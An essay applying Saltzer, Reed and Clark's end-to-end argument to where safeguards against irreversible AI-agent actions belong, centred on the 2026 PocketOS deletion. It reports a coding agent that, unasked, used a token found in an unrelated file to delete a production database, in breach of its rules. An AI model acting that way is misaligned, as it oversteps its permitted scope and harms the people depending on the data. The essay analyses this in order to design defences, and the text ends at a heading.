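# The end-to-end argument and where to place safeguards against irreversible actions by AI agents

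## AI agents and the software between a request and its effect

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model completes a task by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out through software tools. It may edit files, run commands, send mail or change records at a bank or a cloud host. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to reverse, and a mistake can take effect before anyone has read what the agent proposed. Safeguards can be placed in the program that runs the agent, in the outside service that carries out its requests, or somewhere between. The end-to-end argument, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out for computer networks in 1984, offers one way to choose among these places. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 illustrates this choice.

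### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software's live database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. There are two first-hand accounts: *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote on X the day after the deletion, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The accounts match on the call that deleted the database but differ on the access token and the backups.

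The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before releasing them to customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of cloud storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that proves the sender is authorized to act, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request to Railway's application programming interface (API), the set of calls that other programs can send to the service. The request contained the token, the name of the operation (volumeDelete) and the identifier of a volume. The API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database that paying customers depended on. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds.

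Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that nothing in Railway's token-creation process had warned that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest of Railway's four levels, and concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway did have some scoped tokens, although Crane says it had none. In November 2025, Railway's *Use the Public API* already distinguished team tokens from personal tokens, which had access to everything the user owned. Crane's complaint is still partly right, because none of the tokens that customers create for themselves is limited to domain changes. Railway's *Public API* describes tokens that work across a whole account, in one workspace, or in one environment of one project. If the domains belonged to the live system, a token for that environment could presumably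 also have deleted the volume, though neither party has said so.

The agent also had written rules. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it quoted two of them: never to guess, and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks. Crane says these match Cursor's documented instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules. Read literally, the second rule covers git, a tool for keeping versions of code, and not calls to a cloud host. Crane and much of the press called the agent's reply a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and the conversation in front of it. The reply is therefore poor evidence of why the agent did what it did, though it is fair evidence of which rules were in force, because Crane could compare it with the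 originals.

For two days, the backups seemed to have been deleted too. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all backups. PocketOS restored the newest other copy it could find, which was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to pick up rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

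Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both sides told ABC News the restoration took thirty minutes, counted from when Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch, not from the deletion. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps separate offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy was used to restore the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

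Published dates for the deletion vary, but only Friday 24 April, the date Live Science gives, fits Crane's account. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April, wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", and placed Railway's 23 April announcement on the day before it. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a copy of a news report, gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

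### From the person to the stored data

Several programs stood between PocketOS and its database, and none of them held all the facts that mattered.

The principal is at the near end. It is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, in this case PocketOS. The principal knows what it wants and what its data is worth. It controls the wording of the task, the standing rules and, often without much thought, which credentials are stored on the machine. It usually does not watch the individual calls. Crane knew that nobody wanted a volume deleted but was unaware that the token allowed it.

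Next, the model receives text (the task, the rules, the contents of files, the results of earlier steps) and produces text, some of which proposes tool calls. It changes nothing by itself. Its information about a storage volume comes from its training or from what earlier calls returned. According to the agent's own account, which may be unreliable, it had never checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

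The agent runtime, also called a harness, is the program around the model that holds the conversation, offers the tools and executes the calls the model proposes. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a study of updates to personal agents, lists authenticating requests, dispatching tools and storing information among a runtime's jobs. Cursor filled this role at PocketOS. The runtime is the first link that can act, so it is also the first that can refuse a call. It has access to the whole conversation, including the information that the task concerned staging, but it can have difficulty recognising what a call will do. The deletion was a command for curl, a general-purpose tool for sending web requests. A runtime that lets the model run such commands must work out from the text of each one which of many possible actions it will perform, and nothing in this command marked the volume as production. Crane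 points out that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails able to stop tool calls that could destroy production environments. They did not stop this one, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor about it.

Some organisations add a gateway, a program between the runtime and the service that inspects calls and can block them. Neither account mentions one at PocketOS. A gateway can act only on traffic that passes through it, so a command sent straight to Railway with a token found on disk would have bypassed it unless the network forced all outgoing traffic through it.

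The call then reaches the service, the outside system that changes the record. Railway received a valid token, an operation and an identifier. It could also tell from its own records which project and environment the volume belonged to and what backups existed. It had no access to the conversation, so it could not tell that the work concerned staging or that nobody had requested a deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the API honoured the request as it would one from a command-line tool or an automated build pipeline. The service does, however, control whether the change happens, how soon, and whether any data survives it.

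The stored data at the far end also has layers, and a loss that one layer can repair may not be detectable at the layer beneath it. In May 2026 another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command inside the database had destroyed its tables. The answer on Railway's forum was that the host has safeguards for deleted volumes but cannot roll back a single statement run inside a customer's database. At the host's level, the volume was intact and the statement was ordinary use.

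A safeguard is any mechanism that prevents, delays or limits a harmful action or repairs the damage, and the PocketOS case illustrates each kind. The written rules were meant to prevent harmful actions. Railway's dashboard delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, but its API did not. A narrower token would have limited what the agent could do. A copy that Railway still held repaired the loss.

### What makes an action irreversible

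Crane believed on Saturday that the data was lost but had it back on Sunday, so whether an action is irreversible depends on who can undo it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: somebody must have recorded that state in full, the principal must be able to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition, because a full copy apparently existed but only Railway's staff could reach it. On the paper's five-step scale, which runs from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), that would put the deletion at about R3 ("hard to recover"), which covers cases that need a human or an outside process.

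*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, counts an action as irreversible when no compensating action exists "or its cost is prohibitive". A workable definition is that an action is irreversible if nobody, including the principal and the service's own staff, can undo its effect in time and at acceptable cost. By this definition, the deletion of the data turned out to be reversible, but the disruption on Saturday was not, because the copy came back a day too late for the people waiting at rental desks.

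An effect can be irreversible by nature or only because the service offers no way to reverse it. Disclosure is the clearest case of the first kind because, as Waghmare and Sufi note, a backup cannot undo it. Railway also had a disclosure of this kind, though no AI agent caused it. In October 2026 attackers broke into its systems and decrypted stored settings belonging to as many as 100,000 customer workspaces (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* links the stolen keys to about $740,000 in unauthorised AI use. A customer can cancel a stolen key and issue a new one, but cannot undo the disclosure of the other settings or any use of the key before it was cancelled.

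At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion requested through the dashboard, but no time to undo one requested through the API. Nothing about disks or databases required this difference, and Railway has since given both routes the same window. The lack of a window was a problem even without an agent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer writing as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same API call. A Railway employee answered that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread does not show whether anyone looked for a surviving copy. Railway did recover the data after the same call at PocketOS, which suggests that "permanent" described what API callers could expect and did not reliably indicate what data Railway still held.

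*POLAR* (2026), a system that estimates before a call whether an agent could reverse it, makes a similar distinction in its scoring. Each way of undoing an action gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps its full weight *w*, while compensation that leaves some loss gets *w* × (1 − loss). An undo that works only within some bound, such as a deadline, counts in full while the bound holds and as 0 afterwards. Actions that irreversibly use something up and side effects on the outside world score 0 from the start. In these terms, the dashboard's deletion had a bounded undo, and the API's deletion had none that a caller could use.

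Experiments on databases suggest that such design choices matter a good deal. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested agents built on small open-weight models, using tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems in their standard configuration. The systems differed more in what they let the operator undo than in what a mistake destroyed. Permanent loss of protected rows ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The 15% figure should be read with caution because in more than half of all trials with a loss, only a backup copy of one table was lost, and the test setup had purged the log from which MySQL might have rebuilt its data.

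### Which link should have stopped it

Crane argues that instructions to a model are advisory and that enforcement has to be built into the token system, the API and the code that handles destructive operations. Abdelwahab accepts much of this, asking for undo paths and narrower tokens, but would also steer agents away from the raw API towards interfaces that Railway designed for them. Kaya and colleagues compare the case with two earlier database deletions by coding agents, at Replit in July 2025 and at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. They find that in all three, the instructions did not stop the agent and a layer it could not reach saved the data. This supports putting safeguards at the service, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because an instruction that works leaves no incident to report and because some losses are final. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes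 TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that could no longer air.

The sequence of events does not single out one link either. A token limited to domain changes would have prevented the deletion, as would a runtime that held the command until Crane had seen it. A 48-hour delay at the API, or a recent copy held by PocketOS itself, would have made the deletion only a nuisance. Any one of these would have been enough, so tracing the cause of the loss cannot settle where the protection belongs. How, then, could one decide which link should have stopped the deletion?

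## The end-to-end argument of 1984

Network designers faced a version of this question in the 1970s. A message passes through several programs on its way between two computers, and any of them could check it for damage, so designers had to decide which ones should. Saltzer, Reed and Clark gave a general way to decide in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Their ideas grew out of work on the security of Multics, an early operating system, and on protocols for local networks and the young Internet. They did not claim the examples as their own, because engineers had been accumulating them since the 1950s. They contributed a name for the reasoning and an explicit statement of it.

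The end-to-end argument helps decide where to place a given function, such as detecting damaged data. The network could do it, the programs that use the network could do it, they could share the work, or each could do it separately. Saltzer and colleagues argue that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points". The application is the program that uses the network, for example to copy a file. The network cannot provide such a function by itself, although an incomplete version inside the network may improve performance.

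### Careful file transfer

The paper's main example is a program that must copy a file correctly from computer A's disk to computer B's disk despite occasional failures. The copying takes five steps. The transfer program on A asks the file system to read the file from disk. The program then hands the data to the communication system, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B. A communication program on B unpacks the data and passes it to the other half of the transfer program. That half asks B's file system to write the data to disk.

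Saltzer and colleagues list five threats to this process:

- A's disk may return wrong data, although it stored the right data originally.
- The file system, the transfer program or the communication software may make a mistake while copying data from one place in memory to another.
- The processor or the memory of either computer may suffer a passing fault during the same copying.
- The network may lose a packet, change some of its bits or deliver it twice.
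- Either computer may crash partway through, after doing an unknown amount of the work.

One way to deal with these threats is to strengthen every step with duplicate copies, timeouts, error-detecting codes and crash recovery until each threat is unlikely enough. Saltzer and colleagues see two difficulties with this. First, protecting against software mistakes requires correct programs, which are hard to write, and whoever writes the transfer program does not write all the software involved. Second, if failures are rare, brute-force measures such as doing everything three times take more effort than they are worth.

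The paper's alternative is "end-to-end check and retry". It uses a checksum, a number computed from a file's contents so that almost any change to them changes the number. A stores a checksum with the file. Once B has written its copy to disk, the transfer program on B reads the copy back, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, A marks the transfer complete; otherwise, the program starts again from the beginning. Two or more failures on the same file probably mean that part of the system needs repair.

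This comparison handles all five threats without the programmer having to know which one occurred. A bad disk read, a copying mistake, a memory fault and a damaged packet all leave B with a file whose checksum is wrong. A crash leaves A without a matching checksum from B. However, B must compute its checksum from the file stored on disk. If it uses a copy still in memory, a power cut can destroy data that has just passed the check.

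Suppose engineers improved the network until it never lost, altered or duplicated a packet. This would remove one of the five threats to the transfer. The transfer could still fail because of the disks, the copying software, the memory or a crash, so the program would still need its final checksum, which would have caught the network's errors anyway. The perfect network would make retries less frequent without affecting whether B ends up with the right file.

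Scientists who move large datasets still work this way. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) describes a transfer service in which the source computes a checksum as it reads a file. The destination writes the file to storage, reads it back and computes a second checksum. If the two differ, the service repeats the transfer. The check is on by default, and as far as the Globus team knows, users rarely turn it off.

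### The premises

The file transfer case rests on a chain of four claims, which can be written out in general form:

1. The application defines what counts as correct. For a file transfer, B's disk must hold the same file as A's. Intact packets are only a means to that.
2. The lower layer lacks the knowledge or the reach to secure this result. A network does not know what the file should contain, and it cannot inspect B's disk.
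3. The application must therefore make its own check, however good the lower layer is.
4. Once the application makes that check, a version of the same function in the lower layer can save time or money but cannot make the outcome more correct.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about knowledge and reach. This is a factual claim about a particular function in a particular system, so a designer has to establish it for each case. The argument does not show that lower layers lack the necessary information in general.

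The claim that lower layers affect only performance depends on the application being able to try again, as it does in the method Saltzer and colleagues describe. If a file transfer fails, the application can repeat it because the sending computer still has the original. Several of their other examples also allow a retry or a correction. A telephone exchange can lose an occasional call because the caller will probably redial. An airline clerk keeps trying through crashes and delays until the system confirms or refuses a reservation. A bank's auditors look for withdrawals charged to the wrong account, and the same audits uncover database errors, so the bank may reasonably choose a cheap method that makes database errors very rare over an expensive one that rules them out. But the audit comes after the withdrawal, so this works only if the bank can still correct its books.

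The bank example also shows that the argument applies beyond networks. The paper's oldest case is about magnetic tape. In the 1950s, engineers repeatedly tried to build a "reliable tape subsystem" so that other programs would not need their own checks, but they failed each time because of flaky drives, careless operators and system crashes. It became standard practice for every application to have its own checks and recovery plan. Multics followed this practice even though its tape format had powerful error correction. Its backup system added record labels and kept several copies of every file.

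*Two Perspectives on the End-to-End Principle*, an essay on the software engineer's blog Made of Bugs, draws a gloomy lesson and a hopeful one from the end-to-end argument. The gloomy lesson is that joining correct parts is not enough to make a correct system, because correctness is a property of the whole. The hopeful one is that a designer can pick a few properties that matter, such as every transaction appearing exactly once in a ledger, make a small part of the system responsible for them, and treat the rest as optimisation. The hopeful lesson is closer to how Saltzer and colleagues use the argument, because they go on to ask how much effort the remaining parts deserve.

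### How much a partial check is worth

Saltzer and colleagues write that it would be "too simplistic" to conclude that lower layers should play no part in reliability. They imagine a network that loses one packet in every hundred. The transfer program sends the whole file, checks it at the end and starts again if anything is missing. They say only that the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the file. If losses are independent, a file of *n* packets arrives whole with probability 0.99^*n*, so the program needs 1/0.99^*n* attempts on average.

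| Packets in the file | Packets lost | Chance that the file arrives whole | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | about 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Sending a file of 100 packets over such a network is a nuisance, and sending one of 1,000 packets is hopeless, because the program would send an average of about 23 million packets to deliver it. If the sender or a device along the way resends each lost packet individually, the average falls to 1,000/0.99, or about 1,010 transmissions. Both methods use the same final check and eventually deliver the same file.

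The table also shows that, once losses are rare, reducing them further brings little benefit. For the 1,000-packet file, reducing losses from one packet in 100 to one in 10,000 lowers the average from about 23,000 attempts to 1.1. Eliminating losses entirely would save only about another 0.1 attempts. For this reason, Saltzer and colleagues treat reliability in the lower layers as an engineering trade-off. They suggest starting with whatever reliability is easy to provide, then checking whether the remaining errors cause an acceptable number of retries.

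Real errors are less evenly spread than in the formula. The Globus team reports that integrity errors often come in bursts from faulty equipment. When errors cluster, the same average rate spoils fewer files, so the table overstates the problem for such a network. The exponential growth is still a good reason not to leave everything to a single check at the end.

Early checks are better by the arithmetic, but it does not settle who should make them. B's half of the transfer program could compute a checksum of what it has received so far and send it back, so that A resends only the damaged portion. The network could instead correct each error on the link where it occurred, which might be faster. But then every application incurs the overhead of correction, including those that are better off without it, such as a live voice call, where a late packet does more harm than a missing one. The lower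 layer may also have less information than the application and do the job less efficiently. Saltzer and colleagues say outright that the end-to-end argument does not decide this, and that the designer needs to know a great deal about the particular system.

### When programmers trust the lower layer

A partial check can do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (M.I.T.), where gateways, now usually called routers, passed packets between several local networks. A checksum protected each packet on each hop from one gateway to the next. Programmers knew about the checksum and assumed the network was reliable, but they did not realise that nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory.

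One gateway then developed a fault. While copying data from its input buffer to its output buffer, it swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. A 50,000-byte file therefore had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of damage on each pass. The gateway presumably computed the checksum for the next hop after the copying, so the checksum would have matched the damaged data. Many of an operating system's source files passed through this gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare the files with old listings and correct them by hand.

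The checksum caught bits that changed on the wire, as its designers intended, but the programmers wrongly inferred that they needed no check of their own. The packet-loss arithmetic leaves out this risk. Any partial safeguard can carry it, because people may stop taking precautions once they hear that another layer has some.

Later measurements suggest that the M.I.T. fault was not an isolated case. Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge studied the sources of data transfer errors in 2000. *Huge Data is outgrowing the Internet's file transfer protocols* (Partridge, 2020) reports that most end-to-end errors found in that period arose in hosts, routers and middleboxes (devices that process traffic on its way). A checksum that covers only the link between two devices misses these errors. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the Internet's usual method of reliable delivery, adds a checksum that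 covers the whole journey between the two computers, but it has only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. If damage scrambled the data at random, about one damaged packet in 65,536 would pass.

The average error rate can also mislead. *checksum failure is a kernel bug*, an engineer's account of debugging at Twitter, reports that on most days no machine in the company's fleet received a packet with a bad TCP checksum. Then a switch failed and corrupted about 10% of the packets passing through it. Around 0.5% had two wrong bits, which makes it possible, though very unlikely, for the damaged data to pass TCP's checksum. The engineer advises attaching a stronger checksum to each message, since this is easy and adds little overhead.

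End-to-end checks regularly catch errors in very large files. *Cross-Geography Scientific Data Transferring Trends and Behavior* (Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues, 2018) found that corruption "is not negligible for large data transfers". According to a figure Partridge takes from the paper, in about one of every 121 large transfers, the transfer protocol reported success but a checksum of the whole file showed that the copy was wrong. The transfers ran on Globus software, which makes the whole-file check, and without it the bad copies would have looked like good ones. Since nearly every layer of the Internet already checks for errors, this is strong, direct evidence that checks in the lower layers do not guarantee a correct copy.

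The same research exposes a weakness in end-to-end checks, which detect faults without locating them. Shannigrahi and Partridge, in *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet*, complain that hardly anyone investigates why transfers fail, because people simply resend the file, and they doubt this can continue as datasets grow. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* (2002), argues that a check at the endpoints may show that some component is misbehaving, but finding out which one to replace often takes a local check. The gateway at M.I.T. damaged files "over a period of time" before anybody traced the trouble to it. Local checks therefore help diagnose faults as well as improve speed, but the 1984 paper says little about diagnosis.

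### Limits and replies

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument "not an absolute rule, but rather a guideline", and add that one must take care to identify the right endpoints. In *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments* (1998), Reed, Saltzer and Clark gave exceptions, including one for efficiency when sending the same data to many recipients. An application can do this with forwarding servers outside the network, but some support in the network's lowest layers appears much more effective.

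The other exception arises when endpoints can't be relied on to perform a function correctly. Kerberos lets computers prove their identity to one another, but applications that use it must guard against replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. Experience with version 4 showed that few application programmers knew how to do this correctly, so version 5 moved the function into the programming interface they all shared. An endpoint may therefore be the right place for a function in principle but a poor choice in practice, if hundreds of programmers would each have to get something difficult right. Reed and colleagues note that few exceptions had turned up in twenty years, but this one seems likely to recur wherever a function is critical and easy to get wrong.

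Blumenthal and Clark write in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (2001) that the end-to-end argument was always about requirements that the endpoints could meet correctly. If only the network can meet a requirement, an end-to-end argument "isn't appropriate in the first place", a point they credit to Saltzer. This makes the argument easier to defend, but it also means the argument gives no guidance on functions that no endpoint can perform.

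Blumenthal and Clark also point out that the 1984 examples assume endpoints that are willing to cooperate. Both halves of a file transfer program are built to deliver the same file, but the sender and recipient of junk mail have different aims, as do an attacker and the owner of the computer under attack. In other cases the two ends agree and a third party objects, as when a copyright holder wants to stop a transfer or a government wants to listen in. Blumenthal and Clark reach different answers for different cases. A recipient can delete junk mail as effectively as the network could block it, but only after the network has carried it and the recipient has spent time on it. Software on a home computer can keep most children away from pornography, and society may decide that "most" is good enough. A wiretap that relied on suspects to run law-abiding software would be pointless. Blumenthal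 and Clark would keep the end-to-end argument and add other principles, some of them for functions in the network.

Moors criticizes the argument's wording as well as its scope, noting that no checksum can "completely" guarantee that a file is intact, since a damaged file may by chance have the same checksum as the original. This is true, but it does not change where the check belongs. Saltzer and colleagues asked only that the chance of an undetected error be "acceptably negligible", and a designer can make that chance as small as desired by using a longer checksum.

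Most applications, however, do not follow the advice. They leave error checking to TCP, which is part of the computer's communication software and has finished its work before the file reaches the disk. Moors explains that reading every file back doubles the disk access at the destination, reliable transfer is difficult to program, and errors inside a single computer are usually negligible. Application writers trust their own machine but not the network, so they check the data where it leaves the network. Moors concludes that this trust, rather than the end-to-end argument, justifies their choice. The 1-in-121 figure suggests that the trust is misplaced for very large scientific files, but it is not evidence against it for an ordinary web page.

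Moors's main counterexample is congestion control. Congestion occurs when computers together send more traffic than the network can carry. The Internet relies mostly on the sending computers to relieve it. They treat lost packets as a sign of congestion and slow down. Moors thinks this is the wrong place for the job. The shared network can detect when and where congestion occurs, while a sender can only infer it from losses, which on a wireless link may be due to noise. A sender also gains nothing by slowing down, so it is naive to rely on senders to do so on a commercial Internet. Routing is a similar case. Saltzer, Reed and Clark once supported letting the sender choose the route of its packets, but designers have since generally preferred to leave that to the network.

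The congestion example is a stronger objection to TCP than to the 1984 argument. Reed and colleagues had already written that lower layers should give applications "usable means for effective sharing of resources and resolution of resource conflicts", and congestion is a conflict over a shared resource. In *where end-to-end ends*, a message to a mailing list of network researchers, Reed (2001) also denies that the argument makes TCP's design the best for every application. Reed had used the argument to justify the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), a much simpler alternative to TCP. The part of Moors's criticism that survives is its closing test of who is responsible for a result and how far that party can trust the others to secure it. The four premises cover only who has the knowledge and the reach, and a party can have both but no duty, or no wish, to use them.

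### "Keep the network dumb"

Saltzer, Reed and Clark did not recommend stripping functions out of the middle of every system, a position that any useful function found there would easily refute. But many people know their argument only as a slogan that implies this. Marsan (2014), in *Internet Society Panel*, reports that the principle "is often understood as 'smart endpoints and a dumb network'".

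Kempf and Austein (2004), in *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*, trace how the claim widened. It began as a statement about functions that cannot work properly without an endpoint's knowledge. By the time Internet engineers wrote down their architectural principles in the 1990s, it had become the broader claim that the network should carry packets efficiently and everything else should happen "at the fringes". That version had a separate rationale, which was to survive breakdowns. If only the endpoints keep the record of a conversation, a failure elsewhere cannot destroy it. This rationale does not follow from the file transfer example. Kempf and Austein think it unproductive to defend the principle as one "that allows no compromise".

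Readers disagree about how strict the argument is. Mittal, in *End-to-End Arguments and Design Philosophy*, a lecture for students at the University of Illinois, gives three interpretations. The radical one keeps any function out of the network if the endpoints can perform it correctly, even if performance suffers. The conservative one, which Mittal takes from a textbook by Peterson and Davie, allows a function in a lower layer only if that layer can implement it completely. The moderate one also allows an incomplete version that improves performance, provided it doesn't burden applications that don't need it. The 1984 paper is closest to the moderate interpretation, because it says explicitly that incomplete versions can be useful. In 1998, however, its three authors restated the principle more strictly: a layer should carry out a function only if all its clients need it and the layer can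 implement it completely. Anyone who cites the argument against partial safeguards relies on the 1998 wording and leaves out the 1984 paper's packet-loss example.

Reed has several times rejected the slogan that the network should be dumb, and the 2001 message calls it "not true". Intelligence specialised to particular applications should stay out of the network, but designers can make its routing, compression or fault tolerance as sophisticated as they like. *End-End Principle rant* (Reed, 2002) accepts "dumb" as a description of what customers see, since the network does nothing clever on their behalf, but rejects the word for the network's internal workings. *Clarifying the End-to-End Principle* (Reed, 2002) explains why specialised functions should stay out. An end-to-end design lets people later build things on the network that its designers did not foresee. A designer who knew every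 requirement in advance and wanted the highest possible performance would not choose one.

None of these papers is about AI agents, but the difference between the end-to-end argument and the slogan matters for a case like PocketOS. The argument allows Railway's API to check commands before executing them, whereas the slogan would suggest that it should simply execute them and leave caution to its callers. The advice to keep specialised functions out of the network's core does not apply to the API, because the API is an endpoint. Blumenthal and Clark observe that every service attached to the core is an endpoint relative to it, and Reed points out that a server is not "in the network" merely because a network provider owns it. The argument also allows the party that sets a rule to have it run on someone else's machine. Reed and colleagues say that end-to-end arguments suggest "who should provide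 the code, not which box it should run on". On that view, PocketOS could decide that nobody may delete its production volume without a second approval, and Railway could enforce the decision on its own servers.

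## Which parties are the endpoints when an agent acts

The end-to-end argument assigns certain functions to the endpoints, so applying it requires knowing who the endpoints are. Saltzer and colleagues warned that identifying them takes care, and showed why by comparing a live telephone call with a recorded message.

In a call carried over a packet network, the endpoints are the two people talking. If the network has to deliver every bit correctly, it holds up later packets while it resends a damaged one, and the speech becomes choppy. The callers are better off with a short silence or a burst of noise, because a listener who misses a word can ask for it again. If a machine instead stores the speech for later, a short delay does no harm, but accuracy matters more because the person who plays the message cannot ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. The storage system is now the receiving endpoint,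 and the error correction that disrupted the call is helpful.

A request from an AI agent is more like the recorded message. Nobody had built a way for Railway's API to query PocketOS about the purpose of the deletion.

### Two meanings of "endpoint"

The 1984 paper divides a system into the communication network and "the rest", and treats the rest as the application at the endpoints. Clark and Blumenthal's later paper, *The end-to-end argument and application design*, points out that this gives no advice on how to arrange the rest. That is a serious gap for AI agents, because the model, the runtime, the gateway and the service all belong to the rest.

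Clark and Blumenthal distinguish two meanings of "endpoint": the literal source or destination of the data, and the party that wanted the thing done. In their example, a person in St. Louis wants to copy a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She has the San Francisco computer send her a checksum of the file, tells the two computers to transfer it, then has the Boston computer send her a checksum of its copy and compares the two. The computers are the endpoints in the first sense, but she is the only endpoint in the second, and the computers are intermediaries working for her.

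Her check depends on both computers being trustworthy. If the Boston computer were programmed to alter the file but return the checksum of the correct version, she might never find out. She has guarded against damage in transit but is trusting the machines at either end, perhaps without noticing. Clark and Blumenthal conclude that no amount of care helps unless some of the components are trustworthy. The 1984 paper also left this trust unstated. It described the network as unreliable but assumed that the endpoints were reliable and trusted each other.

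### From end-to-end to trust-to-trust

Without those assumptions, a function may belong somewhere else. Many people leave virus checking to a mail server because it can stop a virus before it reaches a computer with a flaw that the owner cannot fix. The server can also detect junk mail better by comparing messages sent to many recipients. Ordinary email does not confirm delivery from end to end, because its designers expected every relay server to handle messages very carefully. Clark and Blumenthal describe a volunteer in Africa who had to use a mail server that often lost messages. The people using it lost confidence in it and made their own end-to-end check by numbering each subject line and writing back to confirm which numbers had arrived.

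Clark and Blumenthal therefore propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". A function belongs at a point where the application can trust it to be performed properly, and the principals decide whom to trust. They picture a circle around each user and the servers that user has chosen. A mail provider that someone picks for its junk filter is inside the circle and counts as part of that person's endpoint. A hotel that redirects a guest's outgoing mail to its own server is outside it, even if the redirection is helpful.

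Different parties draw the boundary of an endpoint in different places, so, as Clark and Blumenthal put it, "one actor's end is another actor's middle". Their examples were mail, wiretaps and music sharing, but the PocketOS deletion fits the same pattern. For PocketOS, Cursor was a tool on its own side and Railway was the far end. For Railway, the other end was whoever held the token, and Cursor was at most an intermediary. For the car-rental firms, PocketOS itself stood between them and their bookings.

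Where to place a function depends on knowledge as well as trust. Even if PocketOS had trusted Railway completely, Railway could not have known that nobody wanted the volume deleted. Clark and Blumenthal think knowledge matters less when choosing between parts of an application, because designers can make any part aware of what the application needs. This is only partly true for AI agents, because Railway's engineers can build in the fact that deleting a volume is dangerous but not what a customer typed into Cursor that afternoon. The runtime would have to send that with the request, and Railway would have to believe it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and list as an open problem the lack of a standard way to describe a task so that a service can evaluate it without trusting the model that wrote the description.

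A function therefore needs someone who has the relevant knowledge and whom the principal can trust to use it. Who fit that description at PocketOS depends on which parties count as the endpoints, and there are three plausible answers.

### The runtime and the service as the endpoints

In the closest match to careful file transfer, the endpoints are the runtime, Cursor, and the service, Railway, with the Internet in between. The action is correct if the service does exactly what the request specified, does it only once and reports the result accurately. This is a sensible way to think about lost replies and repeated requests. It implies that the runtime and the service should make their own checks however reliable the connection is, and that a gateway between them cannot replace those checks.

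By this standard, the PocketOS deletion was a success. The request arrived undamaged, the token was valid, and the deleted volume was the one named in the request. If Cursor had asked Railway to confirm the result, their records would have matched. Abdelwahab describes the API's contract similarly: the caller authenticates and names an operation, and the operation runs. That contract was adequate for deployment scripts because a programmer had decided beforehand what each script should do and why. Abdelwahab contrasts a person, who knows the reason for running a command, with an agent, whose working interpretation of a task "can drift".

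In a file transfer, A computes its checksum from the file that the user wants copied. Here, the closest equivalent to that file is the request, which the agent wrote and which already contained the mistake. Comparing the result with the request can only show whether the service carried out the request as written.

Also, other callers can reach the service without going through the agent's runtime, so a rule that must hold for every caller cannot be enforced there alone. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which covers agents that control laboratory instruments, notes that guards in the runtime can prevent conflicting calls within one agent session but cannot protect against a second program that bypasses the runtime. It recommends a common lock at the closest point shared by agents, scripts and the screens people use. For a Railway volume,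 that point would have to lie behind both the dashboard and the API.

### The principal and the data as the endpoints

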